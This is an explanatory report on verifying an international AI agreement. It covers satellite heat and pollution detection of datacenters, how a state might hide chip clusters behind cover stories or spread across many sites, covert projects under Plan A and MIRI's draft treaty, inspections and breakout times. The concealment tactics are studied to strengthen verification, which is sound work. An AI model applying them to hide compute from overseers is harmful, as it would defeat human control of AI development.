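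Sunlight also makes satellite heat readings harder to interpret. A 2026 study, *The data heat island effect*, used MODIS to argue that land around datacenters becomes about 2°C warmer on average once they start operating. The blogger Masley replied that the satellites were mostly measuring buildings and car parks, whose surfaces can be 20–35°C hotter than grass on a sunny day. If a 100-megawatt datacenter spread all its heat evenly over the ground within 1.6 kilometres, each square metre would receive 12.5 watts and warm by about 1°C. Masley estimates that only 2–5% of the heat would reach the ground there, which would warm it by 0.02–0.05°C.

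This calculation makes waste heat a very unlikely cause of the effect. Masley admits, though, that new buildings don't easily explain why the temperature jumped when the datacenters opened rather than during construction. Errors in the recorded opening dates are one possible explanation. The Pulitzer Center also reported a heat island at a datacenter in Pando, Uruguay, based on 25 years of satellite images, and the same objection may apply to it.

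Analysts can avoid much of this problem by taking images at night, when the sun isn't heating the roofs. According to *Satellite*, a World Meteorological Organization database entry, HotSat-2 crosses the equator around noon, so it also passes over the other side of the earth around midnight. Comparing a datacenter with a warehouse next door would also help, since both roofs would have had the same sun exposure.

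### What thermal images have shown

In December 2025 SatVu released a thermal image of a datacenter in Rockdale, Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, took the image before its camera failed. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* dates the image to around 2023 and notes that Rockdale has a Bitcoin mine that uses about 700 megawatts. SatVu said that the heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were running and which were idle.

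SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images can reveal when a datacenter starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu sells these images to investors, so the claim needs independent testing. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) provides some support from another industry. It describes a HotSat-2 image of activity at a Cuban oil refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. The release also covers a refinery in India and a gas plant in Australia, but no datacenters.

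Heat sensors can most easily show whether a site is running. If one chiller is warm and the one next to it is cold, that suggests only the warm one is on, even if neither temperature is exact. Measuring the load is much harder, because a chiller's surface temperature also depends on the weather, the fan speed and how many other chillers are running. An operator can remove the same heat with ten chillers at low output or five at high output. To convert surface temperatures into megawatts, analysts would probably need readings from the same site at several known loads, and the owner would have to provide the load figures.

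Air pollution can provide similar evidence at sites with their own gas turbines. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the power plant that serves xAI's second Memphis datacenter, Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. A plume is hard to see in a single image, so they rotated the images to line up the wind directions and averaged them over two-week periods. They also subtracted the city's usual pollution.

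The plume first appeared in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour implied by the permit for the site's permanent turbines. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of installed turbines, which suggests that some turbines were idle.

Counting chips with this method would be difficult. TEMPO would not have detected emissions at the permitted level, so a state could hide the plume by fitting standard pollution controls. A datacenter on the public grid would have no plume of its own. Gauld and colleagues also had to multiply their raw estimates by 1.78, a correction they worked out from monitors at seven American power plants. Analysts watching a country that didn't share such data would have to assume that the same correction applied there.

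### Telling AI from other computing

Heat alone can't show whether a site is an AI datacenter or a Bitcoin mine like the one in SatVu's Rockdale image. Both have chillers, transformers and a large, steady demand for power, but the mine's machines can't train AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts. If inspectors treated every large source of heat as a possible AI site, mines would cause many false alarms.

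Ordinary datacenters would cause even more false alarms. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of datacenter power was used for work other than AI. The share has probably fallen since, but websites, banks and government offices still need a lot of computing. Some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, which might look different from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that cooling would be a reliable sign, because other AI chips can use air cooling and a state could disguise the difference.

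Power density is a better clue. A building full of ordinary servers wouldn't need seven cooling towers like Omaha's, and few tenants would need a gigawatt at one site for anything but AI. But a 10-megawatt building could plausibly be a bank's datacenter, a Bitcoin mine or a cluster of about 7,000 H100s. An inspector could tell them apart within minutes by opening a few racks. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellite and infrared images to be especially useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites.

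## Could a state hide a datacenter?

A state that understands what satellites can see could keep a secret site small, put the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, or let analysts see the building and hope they mistake it for something else. Its chances of hiding the site depend mostly on how many chips it needs in one place.

### Three sizes

The table compares sites with 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 H100s. It uses Nvidia's server rating of 1,275 watts per chip, the H100's launch price, and the 14% yearly failure rate from the earlier model of an ageing chip stock. The staff numbers are assumptions.

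| | 5,000 H100s | 50,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power, nearly all of which becomes heat | 6.4 MW | 64 MW | 640 MW |
| Cost of the chips | $170 million | $1.7 billion | $17 billion |
| Share of the world stock at the end of 2026 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Chips that fail each day | 2 | 19 | 190 |
| People who know what the site is for | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Building work | Refitting an existing building | A substation and a large cooling plant | A new campus with its own high-voltage lines |

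The smallest site would be hard for a rival to spot. Scher and Thiergart say it would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, too little, in their view, to help anyone find it. Its cooling equipment would resemble a hospital's. The state's main difficulty would be getting 5,000 chips without leaving a record.

Analysts who looked at a building with 50,000 chips would have a good chance of recognising it as a datacenter. The site would draw more than six times as much power as the smallest datacenters that Clymer's classifier could reliably spot. But plenty of lawful datacenters are that large, and a bank or a cryptocurrency mine could have similar equipment outside, so the state would rely more on a false explanation for the site than on keeping it from being seen.

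A site with 500,000 chips would be one of the largest in the world. Construction would probably take more than a year and involve thousands of people, and the state would have trouble finding enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use chip production to estimate the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million have a known owner. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million. One state would need about half of those untraced chips, from all over the world, to fill a site this large. The estimate covers chips sold by late 2025, and it will rise with the world stock unless tracing improves.

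Koopmanschap and Barten still don't think inspectors could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e. They say the larger one would be difficult to hide, and that its chances of staying hidden would depend on what intelligence agencies can detect by combining all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

Some analysts have suggested that a state might hide datacenters under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether such sites could work at the scale of frontier training, and that nobody has seriously studied how detectable they are. It considers heat, sound and visual surveillance as ways to find them. Seawater would carry away the heat, but the state would still need a power supply, ships and a way to replace broken chips.

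### Why MIRI would track chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should focus on tracking chips, because with distributed training, inspectors would have to find every cluster of 5,000 chips, and they can't count on finding them all. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 datacenters worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Any of those could hold 5,000 H100s without new construction. A state may also have power supplies outside the public grid. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

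Searching buildings would also waste much of the inspectors' time. Scher and Thiergart expect that if a treaty required states to declare every datacenter above 5 megawatts, the list would include hundreds or thousands of sites, some of them running classified government networks. Inspectors would have to negotiate access to each site, and most would have no AI chips. Since the inspectors would be looking for chips anyway, Scher and Thiergart think it would be easier to track the chips from the few factories that make them.

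They accept that larger datacenters are easier to find. They call 100,000 H100s in one datacenter a "large and likely detectable quantity", so a treaty concerned only with sites of that size could rely much more on finding buildings. They don't estimate the smallest site that inspectors could expect to find, and there is little public evidence about sites of around 50,000 chips. They would monitor both chips and datacenter construction, but think that focusing on datacenters may be enough for domestic regulation, because the companies involved are less capable of deception than a government.

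The argument is strong for chips not yet made, but weaker for chips that have already disappeared. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled, enough to fill 132 sites of 5,000 H100e each. A registry that starts today would not contain those chips, so inspectors would have to find them by searching for the sites or by persuading someone to reveal where they are.

### The covert project in Plan A

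The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute a government could hide from a treaty partner. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China move all known AI chips to licensed datacenters that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous datacenters and chipmakers have sales records for the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large datacenters that states could declare.

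A supplement to the plan models a scenario in which China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates that, if both governments are competent, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A discussion of the supplement attached to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* research agenda puts the median at 1.5 million H100e. That figure doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

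The number is so large because the scenario takes place several years from now, when the world has far more chips. One branch gives the covert project about 500,000 H100e at a time when the world has about 200 million, half of them doing AI research and development. The lawful projects would therefore have 200 times as much research compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that having a tenth of the compute makes the automated research that speeds up AI development go about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held all the way down to a two-hundredth, the covert project would be slower by a factor of

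6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

The ends of the interval give 18 and 120. This extrapolates far from an uncertain estimate, but it helps explain why the project thinks a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The paper also considers a secret Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam, which would provide power and cooling water at a guarded site with a different official purpose. It concludes that the programme would probably fail. In the scenario, there is high confidence by 2040, roughly a decade into the agreement, that no covert project exists.

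A covert project could catch up faster with good algorithms, and Plan A would help it get them by making a great deal of AI research public. The plan therefore limits progress in algorithms and lets the lawful projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy. One reader of the research agenda objected that a covert team could also rediscover methods that the agreement had banned. One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones or comes close enough to force them to act. The same author thinks the agreement is more likely to collapse for other reasons.

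These figures are informed guesses. The AI Futures Project writes that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". It lists covert projects among its priorities for further research, including whether governments could act soon to make them much less viable.

The model is less reassuring than the paper suggests if the concern is a covert project reaching a fixed dangerous capability. The argument that such a project would fall behind applies only while lawful projects are allowed to grow. At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in about 10 days.

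### Power, equipment and money

Besides satellite images, electricity records could provide evidence of hidden sites, but national totals would be useless. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A 640-megawatt site running continuously would use 5.6 terawatt-hours, or 0.06% of the total, which is far too little to stand out from ordinary errors in the statistics. Local records would be much more useful, because few customers on a given line suddenly ask for another 64 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore distinguish between what outsiders can detect alone, what they can detect with access to a country's airspace, and what they can detect with help from its utilities. That help won't be reliable if the government that runs the utility is also hiding the site.

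Equipment suppliers see some of the same demand before a site opens. A large datacenter needs transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers, and its builder often has to order them long in advance. If a foreign company sold the equipment, its government could ask where the goods went, but a Chinese project could buy nearly all of it at home. An order for a 5,000-chip datacenter would be too small to attract attention in either case.

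Even small chip purchases can leave traces. C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips in Chinese purchasing records. The sellers had no credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Investigators could find these purchases because outsiders could read the records, and a covert programme would avoid leaving such records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests also watching the black market, including the chip repair trade. It also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as dealers or buyers to catch people setting up unmonitored clusters. Each state would run these at home and could share what it learned. Stings would work well against private smugglers, but a government is unlikely to run one against its own secret project.

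Spending would usually be a weak clue. Companies and banks report unusual payments, but an intelligence agency could hide the $1.7 billion cost of 50,000 chips in a classified programme. That is less than 1% of China's official defence budget of around $250 billion. The $17 billion needed for 500,000 chips would be about 7% of the same budget and much harder to explain.

### The people who know

A secret project also has to take skilled people away from other work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If good AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that could be a similar clue. It would be harder to interpret today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret and engineers often change employers.

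Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people. A person who works on a forbidden project might know where the chips are, how many there are and what they are doing. Baker and colleagues call each method a "layer", meaning a set of checks that could, if fully developed, verify compliance without the others. They class satellite images, along with open-source information, as a less robust supplement rather than as a layer, because the images can't show what a declared cluster is computing and can miss small undeclared ones.

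Whistleblower programmes could start soon because they need no new hardware. How well they would work is much less certain, and Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. The next table shows the effect of the number of accomplices. It uses the same formula as random sampling and assumes that each person who knows about a site decides independently whether to report it.

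| Yearly chance that each person reports | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Nobody knows how likely each person is to report, and the chance would differ between countries. A project with 50 carefully chosen people could be very safe from whistleblowers, while one with 5,000 would run a large risk. The assumption that people decide independently whether to report is also doubtful, because if one employee reports the site and disappears, the other 49 will be less inclined to try.

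Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. One reason, according to MIRI's draft treaty, is that governments would probably sign such a strict agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, and some of the people working on a secret project would share that fear. The draft suggests that national leaders describe reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty, but a leader who had ordered the project would be unlikely to do that. Whistleblowers would also need a safe way to contact inspectors and a safe place for their families.

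Whistleblowers face real danger. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and a detailed description of the site's underground plant. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison.

Even if nobody volunteers information, inspectors could question engineers separately about where they work and compare their answers with the state's declaration. Baker and colleagues say the results would depend on how well accomplices can lie. The host state can also interfere. In 2002 and 2003, many Iraqi scientists would speak to United Nations inspectors only if an Iraqi official or a tape recorder was present.

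Reliable lie detectors would make interviews far more useful, and the AI Futures Project wants faster work on them. In 2008, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, told the Defense Department that detecting malicious intent from a distance was far from having a technological solution, and warned that cultural differences could make the task harder (Aftergood, 2021). Inspectors questioning someone in a room would have an easier task than soldiers judging a stranger from a distance, but would face some of the same problems. A government could also use a reliable device on dissidents. The AI Futures Project wants any development to be open so that no single government or company can control the technology.

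Espionage can work without the other state's consent. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article from the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood the information environment with noise and false material and could make electronic communications less secure. The article also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents, so human sources could also become harder to protect.

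Intelligence is also difficult to use in a treaty because, as Baker and colleagues note, third parties can't easily verify it. A government with a photograph from inside a secret datacenter might not be able to publish it without exposing the person who took it. Other governments would also remember 2003, when the United States told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source, an Iraqi defector, later admitted inventing the story.

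### How hidden nuclear sites came to light

Several states have hidden nuclear facilities from inspectors or rivals. The dates below are approximate where the start of work is uncertain.

| Site | Work began | Discovery or disclosure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | 1958 | 1960 | Aerial photographs and reports from visitors |
| Uranium separation plants, Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector and inspections after the Gulf War |
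| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |
| Enrichment hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

Half of these sites stayed secret for about two years or less, but the Iraqi programme stayed secret for most of a decade. Some governments knew about sites earlier than the table shows. American, British and French officials had followed Fordow for some time before their leaders announced it together in September 2009.

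Overhead images were rarely enough to show what a building was for. American analysts had seen the Syrian building from above before 2007, but its builders had disguised its shape, and only photographs of the reactor inside made its purpose clear. Israeli officials at one point described the construction at Dimona as a textile plant. American experts then visited the reactor there several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium.

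North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex is the closest parallel to a hidden cluster inside a known datacenter. Analysts had watched the complex for decades. After North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009, it installed centrifuges in an existing building there. In November 2010 it showed the centrifuges to a group that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hecker's hosts said there were 2,000.

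This record probably makes hidden sites look easier to find than they are, because the table can't include any that nobody has found. AI datacenters also differ from nuclear sites in ways that would help a state hide them. Thousands of ordinary businesses need servers, but few need uranium centrifuges. Chips don't leave lasting traces like the enriched uranium particles that inspectors can find long after work has stopped. Cheating could also take less time than it does with nuclear material. If a secret site took two years to find, 5,000 H100s could complete the 180-day training run in the earlier example four times.

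In other respects, a datacenter is harder to hide than an enrichment plant. Centrifuges use little electricity, so a plant the size of Fordow can sit inside a mountain without a large power supply. A 500,000-chip datacenter would need hundreds of megawatts and would have to shed heat continuously. The nuclear cases are a poor guide to sites of that size. They are more relevant to sites of 5,000 chips, because a rival would depend on the same kinds of informants and accidents to find them.

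### When weak clues add up

Suppose a rival has five kinds of evidence that might expose a hidden site: power records, equipment orders, payments, missing specialists and satellite images. Each has a 30% chance of doing so within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Five unreliable methods can therefore make a fairly reliable search. But they may not be independent. The state could say that the site is a classified military computing centre, which would explain the power, the equipment, the payments, the secretive staff and the building. If the rival has a 50% chance of accepting that story, and would then dismiss all five clues, the chance of exposure falls to

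0.5 × 83% ≈ 42%

More evidence of the same kind would hardly help, because the cover story would explain it too. A source inside the site would help more. The last row of the table assumes that this source also has a 30% chance of exposing the site, and that the cover story doesn't affect what the source knows.

| Evidence | No cover story | Cover story that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five clues | 83% | 42% |
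| Ten clues | 97% | 49% |
| Five clues and an inside source | 88% | 59% |

At the same rates, the chance that five clues would expose the site within 180 days is lower, at 59% without the cover story and about 30% with it.

Several clues together are weaker evidence if they share an innocent explanation. Suppose 1,000 buildings could plausibly hold a hidden cluster and one of them does. Suppose also that each of four clues is five times as common at a hidden cluster as at an innocent building. If the clues are independent, a building with all four has odds of 5⁴ to 999, or a 38% chance of holding the cluster, which would justify asking for an inspection. But if innocent military computing centres usually show all four clues together, the set is little better evidence than a single clue. The odds are then about 5 to 999, and inspectors would have to visit about 200 such buildings for each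 cluster they found.

A state could lower each site's risk of discovery by dividing its chips among many sites. Suppose it splits 100,000 H100s evenly among 20 sites, each with a 5% chance of discovery in a year. If the discoveries are independent, a rival has a 64% chance of finding at least one site that year, but each site found would reveal only 5,000 chips. A few people would have to know all 20 addresses, and the rival would do much better to recruit one of them.

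## How would the methods work together in a treaty?

Finding a hidden cluster achieves little unless someone can act on the discovery. A treaty would have to specify who compares the factory counts with the registry, who may demand an inspection, and what the other parties may do if chips are still unaccounted for after the inspection.

### What the main designs count

The most detailed draft treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the datacenter. States would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100e in a declared facility. They would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and any serial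 numbers. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. MIRI's May 2026 summary has the same limits on training and cluster size.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Those chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. According to the draft's notes, the limit would be hard to enforce. Clusters of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find and clusters below 100 quite difficult, while the notes are unsure about clusters of 1,000. A low limit is still useful if inspectors can't find every cluster above it, because when they find an undeclared cluster of 200 chips, its existence is a violation and they don't have to prove what it was computing.

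The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the number of chips grow but require nearly all of them to be in jointly audited datacenters, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". Daley imagines an agreement in which the two countries declare large training runs. It is meant to warn each country of the other's progress rather than cap it.

| Design | What it counts | Who counts | Size covered | If the count doesn't add up |
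|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | AI chips and training compute | A joint technical body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts | Clusters above 16 H100e | A query, an inspection, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Plan A | New chips, existing chips and the work they do | Each side's auditors, at the other's datacenters | Nearly all AI chips | Bargaining between leaders, backed by the power to destroy each other's newer datacenters |
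| Daley's example | Large training runs and the chips that could do them | A jointly governed secretariat | Left to negotiators | Access to the site, then penalties that the parties agreed in advance |

Harack and colleagues assess many possible agreements instead of drafting one. MIRI's draft agreement would require chips whose use inspectors can't check to stay switched off until states can verify what datacenters compute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Chip counts would show those auditors which organisations have enough compute to need checking.

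The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, expects a treaty with many members to need a hybrid of existing inspection regimes. MIRI's draft is already a hybrid, with a technical body that resembles the IAEA but must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Both countries would run their own checks, as parties to bilateral arms treaties have done.

### From a missing chip to a decision

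Suppose inspectors at a country's packaging plants count 300,000 finished AI chips in three months, but only 294,000 new chips appear in the register. The table shows how the procedure in MIRI's draft would apply to the missing 6,000.

| Step | What supplies the evidence | Time allowed | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the gap | Factory counts and the register | Up to 90 days between updates | Late paperwork hides the gap |
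| Asking the state | Transfer records and destruction certificates | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The state gives a false but plausible explanation |
| Finding a site | Satellites, power records, informants | No limit | Nobody knows where the chips went |
| Approving an inspection | The evidence so far | No limit | The suspected state refuses its consent |
| Inspecting | A search, and checks of the chips' identities | 24 hours to grant access | The state has hidden the chips elsewhere in the building |
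| Deciding on a response | The inspectors' findings | No limit | The parties disagree about what the findings mean |

The records would work well at the second step. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so the state can't account for missing chips just by saying it threw them away. It could say they were in transit, but it should have given notice of the journey, and inspectors could check the destination.

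The third step is much harder because a request to inspect a suspected site must include an address, and factory records show only that chips are missing. If satellites and informants produce no leads, the inquiry stops. The other parties could still demand more monitoring at the factories to make it harder to divert another 6,000 chips.

In the fourth step, the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, a flaw that negotiators would need to fix. The two countries are initially the only members of the draft's Executive Council, which can approve an inspection of this kind only by consensus. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model for these inspections, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The veto wouldn't apply at declared clusters, where inspectors would have continuous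 access, but a country that was cheating would have little reason to put the missing chips there.

The draft is more permissive about force than about inspections. If a party has credible evidence of dangerous AI development, it may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, but they don't need the council's approval in advance. A government could therefore attack a suspicious building without its rival's consent, though it would need that consent to inspect the building. Each side should have a fixed number of inspections that the other can't veto, as under New START. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so negotiators would only have to change who approves them.

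The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. The draft gives a state five days to answer a query, while the Chemical Weapons Convention gives 10. Even so, the query and the wait for access could take six days together, long enough for 5,000 H100s to pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The 90 days between register updates are a bigger problem, but the parties could shorten that delay by comparing records whenever a shipment is due.

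If inspectors found the 6,000 chips, the right response would depend on what the state had done with them. Chips still in their crates might justify confiscation and closer monitoring, while a running cluster might justify sanctions. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on a series of penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Daley also warns that if a regime discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

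A dispute over the findings could last for years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the treaty on missile defences didn't allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and didn't admit the violation until 1989. Both sides agreed that the building existed but disagreed about its purpose. A rule against all undeclared clusters would avoid a dispute about purpose.

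### Breakout time

A state could also keep every rule for years, then expel the inspectors and use the chips it had declared. Its breakout time is how long it would then need to gain a dangerous lead. The shortest possible time for one training run is

time in seconds = H / (N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

where H is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of H100e, and 0.4 is the utilisation assumed earlier. At the end of 2025, China's 10% share of 20 million H100e would have been 2 million, and the American share of 72% would have been 14.4 million. The last column shows the American share if the world's stock were ten times larger.

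| Size of run (FLOP) | 2 million H100e | 14.4 million H100e | 144 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 7 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 72 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 years | 100 days | 10 days |

A real breakout would take longer because the state would have to connect chips at many sites, stop its companies from using them for other work, and run experiments before the main training run. Nobody knows how large a training run would give the state a dangerous lead. But if that size is near the top of the table, the other parties would have only days or weeks to respond, and sanctions usually take far longer to work.

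An exact count wouldn't lengthen any of these times, but the other parties could use it to estimate how long they would have. Expelling the inspectors would be a clear warning, though the other parties would still need a useful way to respond.

Reducing the number of chips would give them more time. MIRI's draft estimates that if governments scrapped all existing AI chips and the factories behind them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft doesn't propose this, so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI models. It would rely instead on the council's power to cap chip production. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggested relying mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The drawback, as with any freeze, is that hidden chips would matter more.

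The draft would also let the technical body require slow cables inside datacenters. With current methods, chips need much faster links for training than for running finished models, so a state that expelled the inspectors would have to replace the cables before it could train efficiently. That might take weeks at a large site, though the state could stockpile the new cables beforehand.

### Keeping chips within the rival's reach

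Plan A lets the world's compute keep growing, so breakout times would shrink every year. Daniel Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that if the deal collapsed, the countries would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as when it began. He therefore wants the growth to be reversible, with each side able to destroy the datacenters that the other has built since the deal began.

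One method is a kill switch in each new datacenter, controlled by the rival. Another is to build in third countries near the rival, with American datacenters in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then destroy them without attacking the other country's homeland, which should make a wider war less likely. In the example above, losing the new datacenters would reduce the American stock from 144 million H100e to 14.4 million and make each run take ten times as long. The breakout time would return to what it was before the deal, which may already have been too short.

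*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that each country would put its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying both sides' datacenters. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would do the same for reasons unrelated to AI.

The critique also argues that nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger. Radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether a rival's AI research had become dangerous, and the experts would probably disagree. This objection is weaker when the trigger is something both sides can check. The expulsion of inspectors or the removal of 50,000 chips from a declared site would be much harder to dispute than the danger of a new training method.

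The remote sites would have practical problems too. A government that can reach a datacenter to destroy it may also be able to seize it. If China captured American chips in Mongolia intact, it would shorten its own breakout time. Kill switches would reduce that risk, but a hacker who gained control of them could disable a large part of a country's economy. Host countries would also need convincing to accept buildings that a powerful neighbour had a recognised right to attack.

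A more basic objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before anyone destroys anything. In one episode of the scenario, Chinese regulators want to allow a new training method and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents argue until China gives way. According to the critique, international agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race. That may be true, but governments would probably want to see a procedure for disputes before they signed.

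### Who would have to join?

The United States and China would have to join, because they have most of the chips and most of the leading AI developers. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up.

The count would also need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines. TSMC's records are central to any count, and Taiwan's government would be reluctant to hand them to a body in which Beijing had a veto. Astral Codex Ten therefore seems too confident in suggesting that these countries would be easy to bring in because the chip factories are in the United States, China or states closely tied to them. MIRI's draft notes that Taiwan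 accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, though it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could work at TSMC's factories under a similar arrangement, without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status.

Countries that host foreign-owned datacenters, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would have to let inspectors in. Otherwise companies could move their chips to countries outside the treaty. The draft gives countries an incentive to join, because members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while non-members would normally be refused. Plan A would offer other countries datacenters on their territory, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but little voting power.

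It is less clear what the two main parties, the United States and China, would gain. Plan A argues that China would welcome a deal because it is behind and would otherwise lose the race. Critics reply that the American lead in AI models is only about eight months, that China leads in many other industries, and that Chinese leaders may not believe they are losing. One Plan A author accepted that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal, but noted that it would strengthen America's.

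In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms that would attract China are the ones most likely to put off Washington. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections can't resolve this conflict. A deal is most plausible when both governments fear an uncontrolled race more than they value their chance of winning it. On monitoring, Daley similarly argues that a country has little reason to warn its rival if it expects a small lead to become permanent.

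### What would it cost?

Counting would be cheap compared with building datacenters. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost several billion dollars, and verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacenter. For a $50 billion site, that is $50–500 million. The 425 inspectors needed in the earlier sampling example would add only $34–55 million a year in total, at the salaries the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency pay. Under MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the treaty body, so the United States and China would at first share the cost.

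The limits themselves would be much more expensive. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets, require the United States to give up its lead, and delay benefits from better AI. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger datacenters and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Plan A would cost the industry less at first because it allows growth, but each side would invest in datacenters that the other could destroy.

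### Where governments stand

These designs all come from researchers outside government. Official contacts on AI between the United States and China have started with much smaller questions. The two governments held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step involved inspections or chip counts.

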